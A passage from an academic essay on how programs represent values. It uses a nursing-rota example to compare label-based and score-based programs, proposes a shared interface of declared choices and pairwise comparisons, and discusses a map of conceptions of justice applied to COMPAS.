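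The service still has to send out a rota on Monday. Gallie accepts that life often forces people to commit themselves, and argues that they can do so more or less rationally. Suppose B ends up in hospital after a day without a visit. This is a good reason to guarantee a minimum, and even people who still prefer equal shares can recognise that. It might justifiably change the mind of someone undecided, though it wouldn't end the dispute.

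### A common interface with declared choices

Researchers could agree on the questions that every program must answer about its values, and leave the answers to each designer. Osman and d'Inverno already do some of this. They fix the general structure of a value and then list what remains open, such as the language for writing properties, the scale of importance and the kind of average. For the nursing case, two designers might declare the following:

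| Choice | Label program | Score program |
|---|---|---|
| What values apply to | Changes from the present rota | Changes from the present rota |
| Degrees | No | Yes |
| Importance | Separate, as a ranking | Separate, as weights |
| Moral values only | No | No |
| Who holds the values | The nursing service | The nursing service |
| Goals, preferences and norms | None except the ranking | None except the weights |
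| Change with context | No | No |

The declarations differ only on degrees and on how they represent importance. To see why the programs disagree, someone could replace the scores with their signs. X would then get a plus for equality and nothing for welfare, and Y would get a plus for both, as in the label program. So the disagreement comes from the size of the gains, and the service can now discuss whether closing the whole gap is worth giving up an hour of care.

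The designers should make these declarations themselves, because readers often can't work them out. Smart and colleagues used a similar list of 13 questions, and two of them read each paper. They put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the rates they report for individual questions average about 70%. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic.

Programs would also need a common way to exchange results. The alignment function of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues comes close because it scores an unspecified "entity", which could be a state, an action or a whole rota. But numerical scores always rank two entities or tie them. A label program would have to give plans X and Y the same score for equality, which would report a tie even though the program has no information about which plan is more equal. A better interface would compare two options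 and allow five answers: better, worse, tied, incomparable and unknown. Programs that have scores could also supply them.

A similar method can keep disputes over a particular value visible. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka compare six conceptions of justice by asking what goods people are owed, who is owed them, and on what basis. They apply these questions to COMPAS, the program that American courts use to assess defendants. If justice means whatever a free market produces, the program would put a price on liberty, much as bail does. If justice means meeting needs, the program would have to consider what detention takes away, such as a job and a home. In the nursing case, asking the same questions would show that the service has counted hours instead of health, and has considered only A and B when there may be people on a waiting list who get no visits.

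Shared questions can distort the answers, however. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka's map offers two bases for distributing goods, achievement and need. They place fundamental rights under achievement, reasoning that people qualify for them by being human. But being human isn't an achievement in any ordinary sense, and someone who believes in equal rights would probably reject both options. They also acknowledge that the map covers mainly Western thought. An interface for values would need to allow the answer "none of these" and provide a way to add a question when enough designers have had to give that answer.
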